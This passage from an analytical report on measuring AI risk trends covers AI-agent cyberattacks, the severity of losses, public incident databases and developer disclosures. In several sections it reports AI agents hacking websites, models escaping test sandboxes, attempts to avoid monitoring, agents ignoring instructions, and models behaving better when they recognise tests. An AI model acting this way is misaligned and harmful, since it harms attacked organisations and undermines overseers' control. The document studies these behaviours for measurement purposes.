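Some of the increase may have come from journalists and security companies becoming more interested in attacks that AI carries out. The ratio of these attacks to those in which AI only assisted was 13 to 67 in 2025 and 79 to 98 in 2026. For reporting alone to explain this change, attacks carried out by AI would have to have become about four times as likely to be reported, relative to the others. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, which suggests that more attackers find AI worth using,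 but it doesn't measure what they pay.

One campaign from autumn 2026 offers a rough price. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes how Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a hacker's agents try to break into more than 1,200 websites. They succeeded at over 100, using about $5,000 worth of AI processing. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that NorForge put the average cost of a job at about $5, including failures, and the success rate at about 10%. The two figures are related by

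cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

which gives $5 / 0.10, or $50. An attacker who doesn't care which site falls can afford a low success rate. For a company that wants to know what it would cost to break into its own site, $50 is misleading, because most of the sites resisted. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that the figure is an estimate rather than a confirmed bill. It also leaves out the hacker's time and equipment, and no earlier campaign of the same kind provides a comparison.

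The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, yet the agents used techniques that impressed Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades. This suggests that such attacks now require less skill, although the hacker may have been an expert who didn't need to write more. In The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, Check Point claims that AI has greatly reduced the time, money and expertise attackers need, but the company sells protection against such attacks. In Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*, the security consultant Sherri Davidoff describes a quarterly poll of people who respond to data breaches. Signs of AI use had become routine by autumn 2026, though virtually none of the respondents had seen any a year earlier.

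AI may be reducing the cost of familiar attacks more than it is making difficult ones possible. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft official, says in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that attackers still get in through easy, reliable flaws that have existed for years, then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, organisations could make many of these attacks more expensive by fixing flaws they already know about, even if AI models remain as easy to misuse.

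## The severity of the worst events

An industry can have fewer incidents every year and still do more harm if its worst incidents become bad enough. A plain incident rate doesn't show this because it counts a trivial mistake and a fatal one equally.

### How a few events dominate the total

Losses from disasters often follow, at least roughly, a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(-α), for x above m

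X is the loss from one incident, m is the smallest loss the formula covers, and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. A lower α means a heavier tail. Losses above $10 million are a hundredth as common as losses above $1 million when α = 2, but about a sixteenth as common when α = 1.2.

When α is above 1, the mean loss is αm/(α - 1). When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record grows, because ever larger events occur.

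Suppose a company halves the number of incidents its AI agents cause but also gives the agents more access, so that α falls from 2 to 1.2:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 100 | 50 |
| Median loss | 1.4m | 1.8m |
| Mean loss | 2m | 6m |
| Expected total loss per year | 200m | 300m |
| Expected incidents per year with losses above 100m | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Expected harm rises by half, even though there are half as many incidents and the typical one is only slightly worse. The increase might not show up in yearly totals either, because most of it comes from rare, very large losses. In roughly half of all years, the new total would still be below 200m.

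### Bounded and correlated losses

An air crash rarely kills anyone except the people on board and those it hits on the ground. A design fault may affect a whole fleet, but the aircraft are unlikely to all crash at once, so regulators have time to ground the rest. The damage from a flaw in widely used software has no comparable limit, because attackers can exploit it against many users at the same time.

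This limit applies to deaths more than to money. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, and a standard Swiss solvency test for insurers that assumes values between 1 and 2 for most major damage insurance and uses 1 for some aircraft insurance. The Swiss values are default assumptions rather than estimates from crash records, but they are a reason not to assume that aviation's financial losses have a thin tail.

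Losses can also be extreme because many victims suffer them at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. Their expected total loss is $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If the failures are independent, more than 20 companies will have losses in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies rely on one model that fails for all of them at once, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

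*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) argues that the real tail risk in cyber insurance is many companies suffering losses at once. Insurers have comfortably absorbed even large losses at single companies, but simultaneous losses at many could exceed any total they have seen. The paper's insurance claims data from 2020–2024 include over 150 small events with several victims, the "kittens", and only four catastrophes. AI could produce similar losses, because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

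Correlated losses are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether harm that one model causes across many people or deployments is one incident or many. In the example, a database could record the shared failure as one loss of $1 billion or as 1,000 losses of $1 million. The second method would make incidents look very frequent and extreme losses look rare. To measure severity, analysts should therefore add up the losses that share a cause.

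### The dispute over data breaches

Researchers have studied severity in computing mostly through data breaches, in which organisations lose control of personal records. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) examined 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008. Breaches became much more frequent until mid-2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same. For breaches of more than about 70,000 records, the tail exponent α was about 0.7.

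Later researchers disagreed about whether breaches were getting bigger. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 showed no increase in size or frequency. The same was true of the 214 breaches that exposed at least 500,000 records, and the largest breach in the data dated from 2009.

Edwards and colleagues also showed how easily heavy tails cause false alarms. After a correction, a security company's figures implied that exposed records had risen 282% between 2012 and 2013. In simulations with no underlying trend, a rise of that size occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

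In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) reached a different conclusion about size. They studied 619 breaches worldwide of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to early 2015. The frequency hardly changed, but α fell from 0.57 to 0.37. If this result holds, severity worsened while frequency stayed flat, but the researchers had to leave out breaches of unknown size, almost 40% of the events in their data. They also found a maximum breach size, which was about 200 million records at the time and growing. A breach can't expose more records than an organisation holds, so larger databases allow larger breaches.

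Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Edwards and colleagues' main model allowed the typical breach size to change but kept the spread constant, so it could have missed growth in the largest breaches if the typical size stayed the same. Their separate test of large breaches partly addresses this problem. But they also grouped hacking with insider theft and payment card fraud, which may have hidden a trend in hacking.

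*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) analysed hacks separately from other breaches, using US data to 2017. Hacks that exposed more than 10,000 records became 8% more frequent each year, while those that exposed more than a million became 19% more frequent. The α for hacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Other breaches, such as lost devices and accidental disclosures, showed no clear trend in size, so averaging the two groups would have understated how much worse hacks were getting.

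The finding that breaches did not grow could fit either the software-like trajectory or learning. Organisations stored far more data in 2015 than in 2005, and Edwards and colleagues didn't adjust for this. If the number and size of breaches stayed constant, the share of stored records that organisations lost each year must have fallen.

*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) used more recent data, from the notifications that US state laws require, and found that the frequency of breaches was roughly constant before 2020 but rose afterwards at every level of severity. If small and large breaches increase in the same proportion, total harm rises but α stays the same.

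Severity can also fall. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2018) studied 60,767 security incidents at one organisation, where the 100 largest took up 25% of the staff time spent responding. Incidents became less extreme over time, and the study links part of the improvement to the organisation's measures against lost and stolen devices. One organisation is weak evidence about an industry, but the decline fits the learning-curve forecast.

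### Records lost and money lost

Whether severity is rising can depend on the unit used to measure harm. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) found that malicious cyber events had grown exponentially over two decades. An earlier version reported that typical losses had become smaller, and that tail risk was rising when measured in records exposed but not in money. Another version found that financial losses from malicious events had become more severe since 2018, so the result for money is unsettled. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang, Malavasi and colleagues, 2022) found no distinct pattern between the number of records affected and the size of the loss.

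Even if cost does rise with the number of records, the two can have very different tails. Suppose a breach of X records costs k · X^γ, where k is a constant and γ is below 1 because each additional record adds less to the cost. Costs then follow a Pareto distribution too, with the exponent

α(cost) = α(records) / γ

Wheatley and colleagues (2019) cite one estimate of γ at 0.76, from moderate breaches, and another at 0.3, from data that included larger ones. For hacks with an α of 0.35, the cost exponent would be 0.46 with the first estimate and 1.17 with the second. The average cost of a breach is finite only with the second, although the breaches are the same. Anyone who compares the severity of AI incidents over time should therefore choose the unit in advance, whether deaths, money or people affected.

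### What AI incident data show

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI underwriting company, concludes that the upper bound of AI incident severity "appears to be rising". It contrasts refund policies that a chatbot invented in 2022 with wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. The two have no common scale, so this comparison can't show how much severity has changed.

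The worst loss on record also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the tail of the distribution stays the same. The largest of n losses from a Pareto distribution grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). With α fixed at 1.2, ten times as many incidents would make the largest loss about 6.8 times as large. A new record would suggest a heavier tail only if it were clearly larger than the increase in incidents would explain.

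Very few AI incidents have a measured loss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists several prominent cases, including a financial scam, help with planning explosives attacks, explicit deepfakes and the accidental deletion of a company's code, but gives a dollar amount only for the scam, which cost $25.6 million. There appears to be no published count of incidents with measured losses, and estimating α requires a collection of such losses.

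Rough measurements would be enough to start. The nuclear industry rates events on an eight-point scale of severity, and Wheatley and colleagues (2019) suggest something similarly simple and quick for cyber incidents. If AI databases sorted losses into bands that each covered a factor of ten, analysts could estimate α from the counts:

α ≈ log10(incidents above x / incidents above 10x)

If 100 incidents cost more than $100,000 each and 10 of those cost more than $1 million, α is about 1. If only one did, α is about 2, but an estimate that depends on a single incident is very uncertain. The lowest band should start at a loss large enough that most such incidents become public. Otherwise, better reporting of small incidents would make the average incident look milder even if the systems had not changed.

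### How many large losses a comparison needs

The standard estimate of α from n losses above m has a standard error of about α/√n. To tell α = 2 in one period from α = 1.2 in the next, with n losses in each, the difference of 0.8 has to exceed 1.96 standard errors:

1.96 × √((2² + 1.2²)/n) < 0.8

This requires about 33 large losses in each period. As with incident rates, that many losses give only about an even chance of detecting a true change of this size, and an 80% chance requires about 67 in each period.

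Smaller changes in α are much harder to detect. If α falls from 1.5 to 1.3, the mean loss rises by 44%, but an analyst would need about 380 large losses in each period to be confident that α had changed. Even for data breaches, which US states require organisations to report, Wheatley and colleagues (2019) had data on only 47 hacks of more than a million records between 2014 and 2017. A comparison for AI would probably have to pool several years of losses, and the models would change during that time.

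### Near misses as a substitute

Because large losses are rare, safety engineers also study near misses, which Wei and Heim define as events that could have caused harm but did not. In a method called precursor analysis, nuclear industry analysts estimate how likely each near miss was to have become an accident. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) give the example of Japan's Fukushima Daini nuclear power station, which the 2011 tsunami struck. The station happened to keep one external power line, so it avoided the complete blackout that occurred at the nearby Daiichi station. Accident records alone can't show whether Daini was better protected or just lucky.

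The link between near misses and disasters is

disasters per year = near misses per year × probability that a near miss becomes a disaster

Suppose AI agents have 200 near misses a year and one in 1,000 turns into a disaster. That gives an expected 0.2 disasters a year, or one every five years. If near misses fall by half but agents gain enough access to triple the chance that each one becomes a disaster, the expected rate rises to 0.3 a year. A falling count of near misses is therefore reassuring only if that chance has stayed the same or analysts have re-estimated it.

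The near misses also have to start in the same way as the disasters they are supposed to predict. A count of agents that escape from test environments is weak evidence about whether a chatbot will help someone build a biological weapon. As with recurrences, the share of near misses that people detect has to stay constant.

The chance of escalation is hard to estimate when safeguards share weaknesses. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, both will miss one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but one in 100 if they always fail on the same actions. They could fail on the same actions when a company uses the same model to run an agent and to monitor it.

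Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, although mature high-risk industries do. The agent break-ins of 2026 would be useful first cases if investigators worked out what else the agents could have reached and which barriers would have stopped them. Databases that accept only events above a minimum loss would leave out many such cases. Nobody appears to have tested whether near misses with AI predict later disasters, and such a test would need a record of disasters.

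### Before a first catastrophe

Critics can object that a record of small events puts no limit on how bad the first catastrophe could be. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) wrote that a cyberattack costing more than 1% of the affected region's GDP had not yet happened, and called the frequency of such events "deeply uncertain". A short record without a catastrophe does little to reduce that uncertainty. If a kind of disaster has not happened in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release, we can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about 0.75 a year. This is true whether we define a catastrophe as damage of 1% of GDP or of $1 billion, the figure in an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act.

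Extrapolating from smaller losses isn't much better. With 33 large losses and an estimated α of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.8 to 1.6, so the chance that a given large loss exceeds 1,000m could be anywhere from about 1 in 240 to 1 in 67,000.

Even that range assumes that the Pareto distribution holds for losses larger than any on record. For recent hacks, Wheatley and colleagues (2019) found that a Pareto distribution with a maximum and a log-normal distribution, which has no maximum, fitted about equally well. A catastrophe could also have effects that smaller events don't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown.

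Tail severity can therefore provide stronger evidence against the learning-curve forecast than for it. If α fell steadily over several years, the worst events would be growing relative to ordinary ones, and analysts could see this before any catastrophe. A rise in α would be evidence of learning only for the kinds of harm already in the record.

Insurers and regulators could also measure some causes of extreme losses before the losses occur. They could track how many deployments rely on the same model, and how much money an agent can spend or how many records it can delete without a person's approval. If companies gave agents wider permissions while relying on fewer models, the largest possible loss would grow even in a year without a serious incident.

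## What public incident databases can show

Measuring incident rates, recurrence and severity requires records that cover many companies. The two best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database, which relies on a community of contributors, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is automated.

### How a news story becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe how each database works:

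| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read | A news intelligence platform that groups articles about the same event |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Large language models |
| Merging of reports | Editors attach reports to one incident, or occasionally to a cluster of related ones | Software matches articles within a rolling four-day window |
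| Definition of an incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm, directly or indirectly |
| Entries by mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore usually a hazard in the OECD's database but an incident in the AI Incident Database. Both databases' definitions of an incident include deliberate misuse of systems that work as intended. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page features a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That entry is number 1697, but entry numbers don't show how many incidents the database contains.

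By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 84% of them came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped submitting, the yearly count could fall without any change in AI systems.

The OECD monitor depends less on individuals, but its automation can miscount cases. If a newspaper reports a death in March and a lawsuit over it in June, the four-day window may split one case into two entries. One entry can also cover many cases. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry for a news story about more than 300 cases.

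Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much this matters. They checked the matching entries by hand, removing duplicates and stories about general patterns:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
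| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Three of the AI Incident Database's 12 entries for 2025 were reports of safety tests in which researchers had elicited harmful replies, and three more were stories about patterns rather than individual cases. Counting all entries makes the increase look two to three times as large as counting only individual cases. There are also so few individual cases that their increase could be due to chance.

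### Why totals for the same year differ

The Stanford AI Index counts cited earlier, 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, come from the AI Incident Database and show a 55% increase. Another count of the same database gives 346 for 2025, which would make the increase 48%. Careful analysts can get different totals if they copy the database on different days, date incidents differently, or disagree about whether a cluster is one incident or several.

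The date on which a database is copied affects its counts because reports of old incidents keep arriving. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with self-driving vehicles entered the news record an average of 170 days after they happened. The curve they fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days, so most incidents appear within weeks while a few take years. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day and the average 17 days. An early count for 2025 would therefore miss more vehicle incidents than deepfakes, and comparing it with a more complete count for 2024 would understate any increase.

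The choice of date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated self-driving incidents by when they happened, one of their models showed an increase of about 44% every 37 months. When they used report dates instead, the trend was downward.

A larger problem with every version of the count is that it depends on reporting as well as on harm. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and get that record to someone who will report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If 70% of cases get through each step, about 12% of harms become entries. If 75% get through each step, about 18% do, and entries rise by 51% with no change in harm. Small improvements in reporting could therefore account for nearly all of the increase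 from 233 to 362.

The steps also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot response that shocks an American user is likely to get an entry. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, because the harm is spread thinly across many people and no single victim has the means to pursue it.

### A comparison with compulsory crash reports

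California offers a rare chance to check a news-based record against a more complete one. Companies that test self-driving vehicles on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which drew on 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025.

From January 2019, when the two records begin to overlap, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while companies filed up to 22 collision reports a month. The monthly counts barely correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Allowing two months for delayed news coverage raised the correlation to only 0.199, and no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

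Even an unbiased sample this small would follow the filings only loosely. As a rough calculation, suppose companies file an average of 10 reports a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the database catches a random 8% of them. The expected correlation would be about 0.42. The news record's correlation was much lower. Some of the shortfall comes from a difference in scope, because the 75 incidents include some involving Teslas under human supervision and vehicles outside California.

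Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort months into risk phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was impossible in 54% of the months, because the database had no incidents in them, which put them in a phase that the filings never produced. But even the months classed as "endemic and mitigated" using the database were spread almost evenly across the phases in the filings.

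A risk score based on news coverage can rise while collisions fall. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its collision filings dropped from 6–8 a month to almost none. The database's risk score rose over the following six months because the accident and the suspension attracted so much coverage, although the rise wasn't statistically significant.

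Dividing incidents by miles driven did not make the comparison reliable. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 self-driving incidents and companies reported 23.4 million self-driven miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The fitted rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years, but chance could easily produce such a trend (p = 0.274). The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

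Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more by reading the entries than by using a statistical model. They identified Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points from the entries alone, without the filings. This is useful for tracking where robotaxis operate. However, they assume that companies rarely make their vehicles more dangerous, and that risk therefore depends mainly on miles driven. An analyst testing whether AI is getting safer can't make that assumption.

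### Cases collected from posts on X

News outlets tend not to report technical failures that injure nobody, such as an AI agent deleting files after being told not to. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AISI funds, looks for these failures on social media. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. The researchers search X for posts that include a screenshot of, or a link to, a conversation with an AI system, and remove duplicates. They count cases that score at least 5 out of 9 on a scale of evidence for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer didn't intend, or for related behaviour. A case need not involve deception or harm, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify.

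Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. The monthly number grew 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory had recorded over 1,600 cases in 2026 by late August. More than 300 were from July, almost twice as many as in June.

To check whether growing interest explained the increase, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted all posts discussing scheming, which grew 1.7-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold increase. This adjusted figure is better than a raw count, but it doesn't measure harm per use. If people used AI agents three times as much by March, cases per hour of use would not have risen. It also doesn't account for changes in how readily people who see a failure post the evidence.

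The people posting and the tools they use are changing too. Eastern Eye reports that most cases come from software developers, who are often early to adopt new agents. An agent that can edit files and run commands has more ways to disobey than a chatbot, and its steps appear on screen, where a user can easily capture them. Attention may also have jumped in July, when the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public and some users probably began watching their agents more closely. The published comparison with other posts ends in March, so it doesn't cover this period.

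The Observatory is better suited to discovering behaviour than to measuring how often it occurs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several kinds of scheming in everyday use that researchers had previously reported only in experiments. Links to conversations on a company's own site are strong evidence because users can't fake them as they could a screenshot. To measure a trend, the Observatory would need a stable group of users who report every failure they see and record how many hours they use each tool.

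### How far the entries support each indicator

The databases provide only the number of incidents, so analysts who want an exposure-adjusted incident rate have to find exposure figures elsewhere and make sure they cover the same systems and places. Calculating a rate is most realistic for harms so newsworthy that journalists report nearly every case, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes, and least realistic for harms such as deepfakes, which have no usable exposure figure.

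The databases are more useful for showing recurrence, because one well-documented entry can prove that a failure returned after a public warning. A lack of later entries doesn't prove that the failure stopped, since later cases may have gone unreported. The AI Incident Database also doesn't count repeats at other companies as variants.

Public incident databases show little about how difficult attacks are, because entries rarely record how long an attack took. At most, an entry can set an upper limit on the difficulty. For example, if a teenager with no training used a chatbot to break into a company, that attack needed no more skill than the teenager had.

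Abraham and colleagues found the existing severity ratings unreliable, although severity looks like a more promising measure because the worst events attract the most coverage. The AI Incident Database rated 33 of the 75 self-driving incidents negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, even though two of the incidents were well-known fatal crashes. One of the three "substantial" incidents was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. The ratings describe impact on national security rather than physical injury. To study the worst incidents, analysts would have to read the reports and record deaths and financial losses themselves.

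### When biases cancel

Defenders of these databases have a good reply to much of this criticism. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a biased source can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. In terms of the earlier three-factor formula, if p1 and p2 are the reporting propensities in two years,

entries in year 2 / entries in year 1 = (p2 / p1) × (incidents in year 2 / incidents in year 1)

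If p1 and p2 are equal, they cancel, so a database that catches 1% of incidents every year would show the growth in incidents correctly, apart from random variation. Mengesha and colleagues add that the method of measurement must stay fixed.

That condition is hard to meet. Contributors come and go, and some now use AI and translation tools to find cases in other languages. The OECD could change the models that sort its articles. In the Cruise case, the accident that took the cars off the road also increased coverage, so the bias and the risk changed at the same time.

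Stable reporting of each kind of incident isn't enough either if the mix of incidents changes. Suppose a database catches 90% of severe incidents and 1% of minor ones in both years:

| | Severe incidents | Minor incidents | All incidents | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 19 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 500 | 520 | 23 |

Database entries rise by 21% while incidents fall by 49%. Counting severe and minor incidents separately would solve this mismatch, and narrow monitoring questions like those of Mengesha and colleagues have a similar effect.

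The argument therefore works best for one narrowly defined harm, counted the same way each year, when the change is too large to be explained by changes in reporting. A tenfold rise in confirmed deaths of one kind would probably meet these conditions. The 55% rise in all entries between 2024 and 2025 doesn't, because modest improvements in reporting could produce it.

Analysts could also estimate how likely incidents are to be reported, instead of assuming that likelihood is stable. Epidemiologists do this by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. If one database has 60 cases of a particular harm, another has 40, and 20 appear in both, then the first contains half of the second's cases. If cases enter the two databases independently, the first database's 60 cases are also about half of the total, which would be about 120. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor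 aren't independent, because both rely on news. A case that no journalist covers is missing from both, so the estimated total would be too low. Pairing a news database with hospital records or insurance claims would work better.

### What a lower bound can prove

The other defence is that entries set a lower bound on the number of harms. If a database documents six people whom chatbots encouraged to harm themselves, there were at least six. This holds only when each entry is a separate, confirmed case. When Mengesha and colleagues used an AI model to estimate how many harms the 12 self-harm entries for 2025 represented, it gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Almost all of that came from two stories about general patterns, so the range is only as reliable as the estimates in those stories. Mengesha and colleagues still expect the databases to give a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because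 so many cases go unreported.

But a lower bound can be far too low to be informative. Their own estimate for 2025 was about 4 million harmful conversations, so even 110,025 would be less than 3% of it. Two lower bounds also can't establish a trend. If there were at least two cases in 2024 and at least six in 2025, the true number could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Lower bounds are most useful for disproving claims that a harm is rare or absent. If a company reported three incidents of a certain kind and a public database documented five separate ones involving its products, the company's count would be incomplete.

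## What developers disclose and what they must report

AI developers have most of the information that public databases lack. A company can count the conversations people have with its chatbot and the hours its agents run. It can also track which attacks its filters blocked, what misbehaviour appeared in its internal tests, and when its engineers fixed each problem. Outsiders learn these things only if the company chooses to publish them or the law requires it to.

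Companies have become less open by at least one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions on subjects such as usage data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and these changes explain some of the fall. Even so, companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release, which is information needed to calculate an exposure-adjusted rate. An expert panel convened by California's governor found a similar gap. The panel wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that developers don't always volunteer information about their safety practices, testing before release, or effects on the public, as Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect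 from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

### Incidents only the developer can find

On 26 September 2026, Mills reported tens of thousands of incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring. Many were not yet public, which shows how much can remain inside companies. But the total covers any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, and most of the cases had caused no known harm in the real world. The total came without a count of test runs or a breakdown by type, so nobody outside the companies could calculate a rate from it.

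Anthropic published enough about one of its own searches to show how much an incident rate depends on whether break-ins or affected runs are counted. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test runs, and found about 2 break-ins per 100,000 runs. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the three break-ins took place across six runs, so 4.3 runs per 100,000 involved a break-in.

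The search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found these in August and that they included a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

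Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is a rate about 2,600 times lower than three in 141,000. The rate is lower because the wider search included a vast number of runs that showed no sign of internet access, where a break-in was hardly possible, and not because the models had become safer. The smaller denominator is better for measuring risk because it covers runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet.

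The second search found all four known cases, but this is only weak evidence of its accuracy. A search that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about one time in 20, and Anthropic already knew about these four before the search began.

### Why a test rate isn't a rate in use

Companies publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Mills, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of runs. In these tests the model couldn't complete its task without escaping. Most people never give an agent a task like that, so the rate in ordinary use depends on how often similar situations arise:

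escape attempts per task = share of tasks that can't be completed without escaping × attempt rate in those tasks

If the 1.5% rate holds, there will be 1.5 attempts per million tasks if one task in 10,000 is like this, and 150 if one in 100 is. The formula also leaves out escape attempts during tasks the agent could have completed normally, and no published figure covers either kind of task.

The 1.5% rate may not hold outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model's safety as an agent without the extra safeguards it gives customers. Similar safeguards might stop some attempts in ordinary use. But customers will give agents tasks that no tester thought of, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

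The 1.5% rate doesn't explain the tens of thousands of incidents by itself either. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At 1.5%, half a million runs would produce 7,500 escape attempts, and 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. So either the companies carried out more than a million runs, or the total includes many other kinds of misbehaviour.

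Attack success rates in tests also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63.0% suggests that some targets resisted repeated attacks much better than others. A company could make the model look more secure by reporting only the one-attempt rate, which is about one-thirteenth of the rate for a hundred attempts.

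Testers can still compare two models if they give both the same test. In one such comparison, Opus 5.5 made 85% fewer attempts to get around boundaries than Opus 5. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that the test covered about 2,000 scenarios. But the system card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests. A reader who saw only one of these results would misunderstand how the model had changed.

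### A careful company can look worse

Reporting propensity has two parts when a company reports on itself, because the company must find an incident before it can decide whether to publish it:

published incidents = incidents × share found × share of those published

Suppose two companies have the same amount of use:

| | Incidents | Company finds | Company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 100 | 80 | 60 |
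| Careless company | 300 | 60 | 12 |

The careful company has a third as many incidents as the careless one but publishes five times as many. If customers and journalists judge companies by the published number, they reward the careless company, which publishes fewer incidents because it doesn't look for them.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. A company that had never searched its records would not have had this reason to raise its rating.

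Voluntary reports also vary too much to compare. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. Length is a crude measure of openness, though, and OpenAI did publish a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz wants every developer to run all the tests that any developer runs, so that no company could leave out a test on which its model does badly. That would be more useful than comparing page counts, but the companies would still be grading their own models.

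Outside evaluators help with that, but they depend on the companies for access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this arrangement itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

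### What companies must report

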